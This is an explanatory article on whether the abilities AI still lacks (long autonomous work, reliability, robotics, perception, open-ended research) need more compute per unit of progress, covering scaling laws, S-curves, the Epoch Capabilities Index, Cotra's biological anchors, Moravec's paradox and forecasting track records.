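# Whether the Capabilities AI Still Lacks Are Harder per Unit of Compute than Those It Has

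## What would it mean for the missing capabilities to be harder per unit of compute?

AI systems have improved fastest at text, code and mathematics, while developers have used steeply rising amounts of computing power on them. Other abilities have lagged: working alone for long stretches, succeeding every time instead of most of the time, handling physical objects, and doing research where nobody knows beforehand what a good answer looks like. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether more computing power will bring these abilities as readily as it brought the others. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use "harder" to mean several different things.

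### Compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because the totals are so large, researchers write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 FLOP is ten times as much.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program goes through a vast amount of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next fragment. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages use training compute. The finished model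 uses inference compute to answer questions, and developers can increase that too by letting it write out intermediate steps first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after initial training, including longer reasoning, but adds that larger initial training runs still help.

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

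To see what the money buys, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also fit scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data or size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) works with this one:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and 1.69 is the part that scaling can't remove. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data has a calculated error of 2.13. Increasing both tenfold takes roughly a hundred times the training compute and lowers the error to 1.91. Another tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.80, so the second hundredfold increase in compute reduces the error by about half as much as the first.

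Few people care about prediction error for its own sake, so the paper adds an S-shaped curve that converts error into the probability of succeeding at a task. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time when its error is 2.0, and the curve has a steepness of 20 in the standard logistic formula. The drop in error from 2.13 to 1.91 then raises the success rate from about 7% to about 85%. On another task, where the model needs an error of 1.75 to succeed half the time, the same drop leaves it failing more than 95% of the time.

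### Threshold, slope and everything else

S-curves also make the meanings of "harder" exact. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Three numbers determine the curve's shape: the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, the steepness, and the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows.

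A capability can be harder because its threshold, the compute at which success reaches a set level such as 50%, is higher. Near that threshold, success still climbs as fast as it did for other capabilities. A capability can also have a lower slope, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds less. Or success may depend on something that compute does not supply, such as recordings of robots handling objects, feedback that takes months to arrive, or a mechanical hand with a good enough sense of touch. The ceiling on success then stays low until someone supplies what is missing.

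Four hypothetical tasks illustrate different ways a capability could be harder per unit of compute. Suppose compute is 10^24 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year. Task A reaches 50% success at 10^24 FLOP and needs two tenfold increases in compute to go from 10% to 90%. Task B has the same slope but reaches 50% only at 10^26 FLOP. Task C also reaches 50% at 10^24 FLOP but has half the slope. Task D stays at 5% at any amount of compute.

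| Compute (FLOP) needed for | 10% success | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26.1 |
| Task B | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28.1 |
| Task C | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^28.2 |
| Task D | never | never | never | never |

Task B needs a hundredfold increase in compute first, which takes about 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth (log 100 / log 4). It then follows the same curve as Task A, 3.3 years later, so a forecaster who watched Task A can predict it well. Task C needs four tenfold increases to go from 10% to 90%, which takes 6.6 years, compared with 3.3 for Task A. It reaches 10% sooner than Task A, so a task with a shallow slope can look promising early on. No date can be given for Task D.

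Whether Task B or Task C is harder depends on the required success rate. At 90%, Task B needs ten times as much compute as Task C. At 99%, they need about the same amount, and above that Task C needs more. Someone who wants an impressive demonstration and someone who wants a dependable product could therefore correctly rank the two tasks in opposite orders.

The waiting times also depend on things that have nothing to do with the tasks. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, Task B's wait shrinks to 2.9 years. If growth fell to 2.5 times a year, the current rate for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, it would stretch to five. (The invented thresholds are modest by real standards: Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.)

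Individual tasks rarely follow such clean curves. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how AI agents improve as they work longer in an environment, reports that an S-curve very closely fit the average of 134 tasks for each of five models. Single tasks followed noisy, idiosyncratic paths, and the fit improved steadily as more tasks were averaged. The paper measures improvement over time, not compute, but the same pattern probably holds for compute, so it is safer to think of Tasks A to D as families of similar tasks.

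A flat line can also result from a badly designed test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with inference budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size on the main ones. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget on expert-level mathematics, command-line computer work and a broad test of expert knowledge, but gains were weaker elsewhere. They warn that a weak response can mean either that extra compute doesn't help on that task or that the test prevents the model from using it, through a time limit, a cap on the number of turns, or no chance to revise an answer. A task that looks like Task D may therefore be like Task B.

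### Why what remains is always harder

At any given date, AI can do the tasks whose compute thresholds it has already passed. The remaining tasks have higher thresholds or depend on something other than compute. The claim that they are harder is therefore partly true by definition. It was just as true in 2020, and AI can now do much of what it couldn't do then.

The way people use AI strengthens the effect. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, discuss an example in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), an exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*. Someone had proposed tracking AI by the percentage of live issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, that AI solves instead of people. Cotra objected that once AI can handle a certain type of issue, programmers will give it every issue of that type, and the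 ones still open will be those it can't solve. The open issues would so look difficult at every date, however much the models had improved.

Sorting tasks by threshold says nothing about their slopes. A task that needs 10^28 FLOP may be as steep as Task A or as shallow as Task C. (There is a small exception. If "done" means 90% success instead of 50%, the sorting does leave some shallow tasks behind: at 10^25 FLOP Task A has cleared the bar and Task C has not.)

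We also can't infer how the thresholds are spaced from the fact that the missing capabilities need more compute. Suppose each task in a series needs ten times the compute of the one before. If compute grows at a constant percentage rate, AI will master the tasks at regular intervals, even though each is harder than the last. For progress to slow while compute keeps growing at that rate, the ratio between successive thresholds has to increase, performance has to improve less each time compute is multiplied, or something other than compute has to run short.

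### The two views

The low-hanging-fruit view is that AI first gained the capabilities that needed little compute, that those left will need more compute for each step of progress, or both. A related, older idea is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines manage adult reasoning more easily than a toddler's perception and movement. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, stated the low-hanging-fruit view at a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, saying "The low-hanging fruit is gone. The hill is steeper" (Dataconomy, *Why Google's CEO thinks AI development is about to get harder*, 2024). News had just come out that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessor by less than earlier models had on theirs.

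Pichai's full remarks were milder than that line. According to Landymore's *Google CEO Says Easy AI Gains Are Over*, Pichai did not fully accept that AI was hitting a wall, saw no reason why developers could not keep scaling up, and expected models to get better in 2025 at reasoning and at carrying out sequences of actions. He said that adding compute had brought quick progress at the start, but that the next stage would also need deeper breakthroughs. This is closest to the view that existing methods will yield less progress per unit of added compute than before, and that better methods are the remedy.

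Stanford's AI100 expert panel reached a related conclusion in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The data and cost problems are separate. A data shortage means that progress depends on something other than compute, while compute can become too expensive because of its price, without any capability needing more of it. Longer reasoning also uses compute, at inference.

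Narayanan's version of the argument, in the *Asterisk* exchange, mostly describes Task D. It holds that much of the learning has to happen inside real organizations doing real work, which limits how fast systems can learn. A system that books travel, for example, has to encounter real failures before it can learn from them. Those failures take time to collect, and people may not want to be test subjects while the bugs are worked out. Narayanan also emphasized the consequences of errors to explain why tools that write research reports had proved more useful than agents that shop, and doubted that more compute alone would make agents reliable.

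The steady-progress view is that scaling will bring the missing capabilities at about the rate it brought earlier ones. Its main support is past progress, which Epoch AI describes as a story "dominated by scale", in which more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance. But a trend on tasks with plentiful data does not answer Narayanan's argument. In reply, Cotra said that AI companies hope heavy reinforcement learning where data is easy to get will transfer to areas where it is scarce. Cotra suggested that after 10 million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of 10 million, to learn a lawyer's job. Compute used on games would then replace most of the missing data, and Task D would become more like Task B. Cotra thought this could work but did not say it would.

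Both treated transfer as the central issue. Narayanan said the most convincing result would be to build some real-world capability wholly or mostly in a laboratory, whether driving a car, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. The newest evidence does not settle the wider question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR still finds exponential growth in some capabilities, and that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

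### Why forecasters care

When forecasters have been wrong about AI, they have mostly underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), for predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those predictions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate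 new technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

That record favors extending trends, but all four AI questions were about tests with answers that someone can mark. Forecasters who discount the trend will probably underestimate AI again if the missing capabilities resemble Task B, but those who trust the trend because of 2022 will overestimate it if they resemble Task C or Task D. Cotra has so far erred on the low side. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged in March that software forecasts made in January, which started from past trends, were already much too conservative.

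Opinions still differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that agreement, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Slow progress in robotics cannot explain such distant dates, because the definition leaves out physical work. Compute could still matter, because a system that needed vast amounts of inference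 for each task would exceed the cost limit.

The panel's short-range forecasts soon became outdated. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. In November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI's speed-up of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

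## How can the compute that a capability requires be measured?

Developers can count the operations in a training run, but they can't tell from the total how many went into learning algebra and how many into learning to book a flight. Researchers therefore infer how much compute a capability requires from how success rises as compute grows. For things AI can't do yet, they have to make assumptions about how a model would learn them.

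### Predicting error, then success

The example in the previous section used a common two-step method: a scaling law gives a model's error, and an S-shaped curve converts that error into success. With training compute C as the only input, the scaling law is:

error = E + A / C^α

E is again the part that scaling can't remove, and researchers choose A and α to match the results of past runs. The exponent α determines how much extra compute reduces the removable error. Halving that error takes about a million times the compute when α is 0.05, and about three times when α is 0.6. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing training data, uses those two values as the limits for α when fitting the curve. For language models α is often small, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning. It can also differ between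 experimental settings, so a curve that fits small models may not hold for much larger ones.

The second step explains how a smooth fall in error can look like a sudden gain in ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting any one step wrong:

| Compute | Chance of error at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
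|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 10× | 20% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 100× | 10% | 18 | 12% |
| 1,000× | 5% | 19 | 36% |
| 10,000× | 2.5% | 19.5 | 60% |

As compute increases, scores on a test that gives credit only for complete solutions stay near zero at first and then rise steeply. If the same test gave credit for each correct step, most of the gain would come at the start.

Researchers disagree about whether all sudden jumps are like this. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts two explanations. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent jumps can come from how a test is scored, while Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some jumps are real and occur once a model's error falls below a certain level. If Schaeffer's explanation holds for a task, a finer measure would show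 progress before the jump and let researchers estimate the threshold, but if Du's holds, it might show no progress. Pass-or-fail scores stay flat before the jump in either case, so someone who has only those scores can't tell the task from Task D, the hypothetical task that never improves.

Multiple-choice tests cause a related problem, because they usually count only the answer that the model ranks highest. A model can raise the probability it gives the right answer from 20% to 30% and still get no credit, because it gives a wrong one 35%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this loss of information as one reason scores are harder to predict than error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that no simple family of curves fits every task. It instead uses a neural network to predict accuracy from how a model's error changes on individual tokens,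 rather than on average. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44% better than S-curves did. If the curve fitted to a task has the wrong shape, its slope means little, which makes it hard to compare tasks by their slopes.

Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, leave out the error step. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the scores on twelve benchmarks directly to training compute:

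−log(success) = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues first rescale multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. Each benchmark gets its own A and α, so the formula can separate threshold from slope. If α is 0.5, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 480 times as much compute. If α is 0.25, it takes about 230,000 times as much. When smaller runs were used to predict larger ones, the direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think errors from the first step of the two-step method grow in the second.

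Their results also show how much the compute a capability appears to require can depend on the training data. When they trained models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture with added code and mathematics, the models did no better than chance on the code and mathematics tests. Someone who had seen only those runs could have concluded that more compute doesn't help with mathematics.

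A more basic limit is that the method can't estimate how much compute a missing capability requires while models' success rate on it is still zero. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such results are too noisy to fit, and they found that prediction becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. The method can therefore compare only tasks that models have begun to solve.

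### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A single benchmark is informative only for a short time. Early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the top. Examiners face a similar problem when they compare students who took different exams, and they use item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Their work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which Epoch AI ranks models on one scale. The formula is:

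score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 31% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 79%. None of these values is known beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores, which come from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

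The zero point and the units are arbitrary. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Compute plays no part in the scores, so Ho and colleagues can then compare the two without assuming a link in advance. They use the formula

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

in which k is the return to compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k they need models that differ in compute but not in method, and they found three such families, all from Meta. The values were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. On the average value of 0.168, tenfold compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, of which Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 to better methods.

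The value of k converts a difference in difficulty into a difference in compute. If one benchmark is a unit harder than another, reaching 50% on it takes e^(1/k) times as much compute with unchanged methods. That is about 150 times as much with the LLaMA 2 value of k, 380 with the average and 4,200 with the LLaMA 3.1 value. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much and are suspicious of that estimate. Until someone explains the difference, the ECI is much better for ranking benchmarks by difficulty than for estimating how much more compute the harder ones require.

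They also relate capability to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Together with the average k, that relation implies that models trained with ten times the compute have time horizons about four times as long. This is a rough guide at best, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that multiplying task length by a given factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount.

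The index also allows a rough comparison of how steeply scores rise on different tests. In Epoch AI's data for interpreting the index, scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rise from 11% for LLaMA-7B to 90% for GPT-4, over 26 ECI points. Scores on the OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, rise from 10% for Llama 3.1-405B to 87% for GPT-5 mini, over only 16 points. Progress on the harder test came later but was steeper, the opposite of what we would expect if harder capabilities had shallower slopes.

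Two things weaken that comparison. First, a benchmark's slope partly reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models pass most of them at around the same time. Second, models that reason at length before answering arrived while AIME scores were rising, so part of the increase comes from inference compute, which the ECI doesn't hold constant. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that the ECI takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different levels of thinking effort.

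The ECI has further weaknesses as a way to compare whole areas of work. It describes each model with a single number, although Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that developers' models have different strengths. The separate scores for software and mathematics can't be used to tell which subject needs more compute, because Epoch AI scales both to the general index. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them yet. Few developers disclose the training compute of their recent closed models. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, but not robotics.

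### Starting from the length of feedback

Both of these methods require AI to have some measurable success at the task. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that it works poorly for tasks AI can't do at all. For those tasks, Erdil recommends reasoning from the human brain, the available data and the cost of feedback.

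Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, had made a forecast of this kind. TAI is transformative AI, which in Cotra's report means AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. The central formula is:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience. H, the effective horizon length, is the average number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. N is the number of such trials that training requires, and it grows with the model's size.

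Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. Such a model might use 10^11 FLOP per second and have 3 billion parameters, for which the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^10 trials. A person needs hours to learn a game, so Cotra sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Multiplying the FLOP per second, the number of trials and H gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million in 2020.

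If one second of experience were enough to judge each trial, the same model would need 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If judging each trial took a day of experience, the model would need 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 86,400 times as much, because a day has 86,400 seconds and the formula multiplies everything else by H. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching the higher figure would take about seven years longer. A longer horizon raises the threshold, as for Task B, and the formula has no term for slope.

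Cotra thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years for transformative AI, and called it the biggest source of uncertainty. The median estimate of the compute required was 10^31 FLOP if feedback takes about half a minute, 3 × 10^34 FLOP if it takes about nine hours, and 10^38 FLOP if it takes about a year.

Models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, though their developers did not train them mainly on day-long trials. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, written when the best models managed tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, the AI Futures Project guesses that about 90% of training tasks consisted of predicting the next token and 9% of simple coding problems or short essays. Training mainly on day-long trials would also have taken too much compute. Even Cotra's model with 3 billion parameters would have needed 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the largest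 training run Epoch AI knows of, and the leading models are far bigger. Using the length of the task as H would therefore have badly overestimated the compute required.

Cotra recognized that H could be much shorter than the task, for several reasons: people can reward steps that usually lead to good results, a model can build long arguments from short ones, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played games of about 20 minutes but learned with a horizon of about two minutes. It may also be that only a few training trials take long to judge. If one trial in a thousand takes a day to judge and the rest take a second, the average is 87 seconds, and compute rises 87-fold instead of 86,400-fold. If one in a hundred takes a day, it rises about 865-fold. Cotra described one view in which nearly all the learning comes from training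 with quick feedback and another in which training with slow feedback uses most of the compute. Cotra at first leaned towards the second view but ended up very unsure. For software, the first view now looks much closer to the truth.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, instead rules out the shortest horizon because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds but is not yet generally capable. But METR's horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's measures how much experience a model needs to learn from one trial. A model that does day-long work after training on feedback that takes seconds is evidence for a short H.

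The article is more convincing on why Cotra's dates were too late. Cotra greatly underestimated how much better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result. The article compares an expected improvement of about 30% a year with an actual one of about 200%. With growth in computing power included, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had assumed. At the higher rate, an 86,400-fold increase takes under five years.

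The formula can in principle compare any two tasks, including research projects and robot work that no AI has managed. But it needs a value for H, and the success with software doesn't establish that value for work where early signs are a poor guide to the final result. The compute requirement also depends on how well the system learns. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30, which is evidently enough to learn whatever a 30-year-old can do. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. On this argument, AI still lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's, and finding one might itself take a great deal of compute.

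### Giving one model more inference compute

Data and methods often change along with training compute, which makes its effect hard to isolate. With inference compute, researchers can take one finished model and let it think for longer. Epoch AI's data contain such comparisons for the OTIS Mock AIME and for FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems:

| Model | Thinking budget (tokens) | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
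|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 22% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16,000 | 47% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32,000 | 53% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64,000 | 58% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32,000 | 78% | 10% |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each doubling of the budget beyond 16,000 tokens added five or six points on the AIME and nothing on FrontierMath. From that model alone, FrontierMath looks like Task D. But the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubled its FrontierMath score when it could think, so the flat line was probably the low end of a curve. (The budget is an upper limit, not a measurement of the compute used, and small differences between scores this low could be chance.)

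Krajewski and colleagues found something similar when they let models try programming problems repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, success followed a regular curve as the number of attempts grew, and the curve was steeper for models with more training compute. A task's inference slope therefore depends on the model, and a task on which extra inference compute helps little today may benefit more from it with the next model.

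Returns also differed between benchmarks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described in the previous section, which cover more kinds of work. But to compare the capabilities AI still lacks with those it has, researchers would need separate curves for long projects, robot manipulation and open-ended research, using the same measure of compute as the curves for text and code. Krajewski and colleagues fit a curve to each of their twelve benchmarks, but these all test language, knowledge, mathematics or programming with answers that a program can mark. Their slopes can't show whether a robot's success at folding laundry would rise more slowly than scores on these benchmarks with each tenfold increase in compute.

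## Why might AI have learned the cheap capabilities first?

Because we lack compute curves for robots or long projects, the low-hanging-fruit view relies mostly on explanations of why AI's abilities arrived in the order they did. Some of these explanations imply that the later abilities need more compute, while others imply only that developers haven't yet supplied something else.

### The argument from evolution

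In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by arguing that evolution had spent a billion years on seeing and moving, but perhaps less than 100,000 years on abstract thought. On this view, abstract thought seems especially hard only because people are bad at it. Arvind Narayanan quotes both passages in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, and then argues against them.

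Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thought the explanation partly right but incomplete, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's own explanation starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as roughly one operation, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, about as much as one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Over the first 30 years of life, about a billion seconds, the total is 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

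Our genes can't hold the results of that learning. If each synapse takes up one byte, a brain holds 100 terabytes of information. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less, and we share a significant part of it with plants. The genome has room for the brain's design, a learning method and some instincts, but not for what an adult knows. In AI terms, evolution produced a way to build and train the network but did not train it.

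Since the largest AI systems already match or exceed the brain in compute, and learn from far more data, the brain's remaining advantages must come from better learning methods. The brain's methods aren't better for every task. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about the text. Erdil expects the brain's lead to be greatest in old skills that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, because natural selection works slowly and only improves traits that help organisms reproduce. Seeing and grasping meet both conditions, while mathematics meets neither. Communication is old, but speaking well helps little when nobody else can.

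Selection also makes the abilities it has refined look easy, because it leaves little difference between people. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup, while some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. We tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of the rest, so we rate chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling our muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. As a rough forecasting rule, the larger the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI should manage the task.

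The weak step in the argument is inferring that a skill is hard to copy because it is old. If evolution found the best possible design early on, the extra time added nothing. Erdil concedes this but replies that AI's poor results on some old skills suggest that evolution did keep improving those skills. But the theory is supposed to explain those poor results, so they can't also be strong evidence for it.

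It is also unclear how much of the brain's advantage comes from its learning method and how much from knowledge that infants start with. A few megabytes could hold a good deal of such knowledge. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) attributes the paradox to the lack of a similar foundation in language models, which learn complex abilities directly from text, whereas people build them on simple ones they have from early childhood. If the advantage is mostly knowledge, developers might be able to supply it with the right data, without first matching the brain's learning method.

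### The forecast and what happened

In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, including AI research. Erdil also expected early automation of software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images) and substantial parts of senior management, although a shortage of data might delay management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but Erdil did not count them among the difficult cases.

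By late 2026 this order looks mostly right. Models complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, speed up AI research, and have proved long-open conjectures in mathematics. The prediction about software was fairly safe in 2024, when models already wrote useful code. The prediction about science was bolder. A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues had treated a task's need for scientific skill as a reason to expect language models to struggle with it, while Erdil argued that it was a reason to expect them to do well.

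Perception has lagged, as the forecast implied. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which topped most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The AI model GPT-image-2 had turned the original diagrams into realistic photographs. AI could produce scenes that leading models usually could not interpret, which fits Erdil's ranking of digital art ahead of perception.

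Newer models did better on a different test in November. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had answered correctly. With three tries per question, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%, but no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models found too easy, so the scores understate how well models see in general. The change between models may be more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.2% of the same questions, 28 points fewer than Astra, though part of that gain could come from the screening if it removed mainly questions that older models could already answer.

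Robots have advanced faster than some specialists expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as using a key and cleaning a greasy pan, and thought the hardest might take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. Rapid progress from a low starting point doesn't contradict Erdil's forecast, which was about the order in which capabilities would arrive.

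However, the evolutionary age of a physical skill does not predict very well how early robots learn it. Robots can run and do backflips, while many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Running is also a very old skill, so something other than evolutionary history must explain why robots manage it first. In Gordon (2025), *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, explains that an acrobatic robot touches nothing except the ground, whereas a person reaching for a bottle uses vision to correct the movement continuously.

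### Free text and automatic scores

A simpler explanation is that text was abundant and mostly free. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, says that training a reasoning model requires tens of trillions of tokens. The internet supplied them but, as Fortune (2026) notes, it has no comparable store of data on robots handling objects. Long projects leave a finished report or program, but rarely a record of the abandoned drafts and conversations that shaped it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* adds that experts often know answers they have never bothered to write down.

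People tend to write about what they find difficult and leave out what comes naturally. Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions for moving your arm while you clean a greasy pan, because people know how to do it but can't put it into words. This makes the data explanation hard to separate from Erdil's, since the old skills we exercise without thinking are also the ones missing from the internet.

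The two explanations lead to different predictions when an old skill has left plenty of data. Recognizing objects is an ancient skill, but the web is full of captioned photographs, and AI learned to do it well in the 2010s. Other parts of vision took longer. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that leading models seem to have mastered complex visual tasks before simple ones. Su and colleagues include a picture of a fox that faces forward with its eyes turned to the left. When four leading models were asked about it three times each, they always answered that the fox was looking at the observer. Recognizing an animal and noticing where it is looking are both very old skills, so evolution can't easily explain why models can do one but not the other. Captions may explain it, because they usually name the animal and seldom mention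 its gaze.

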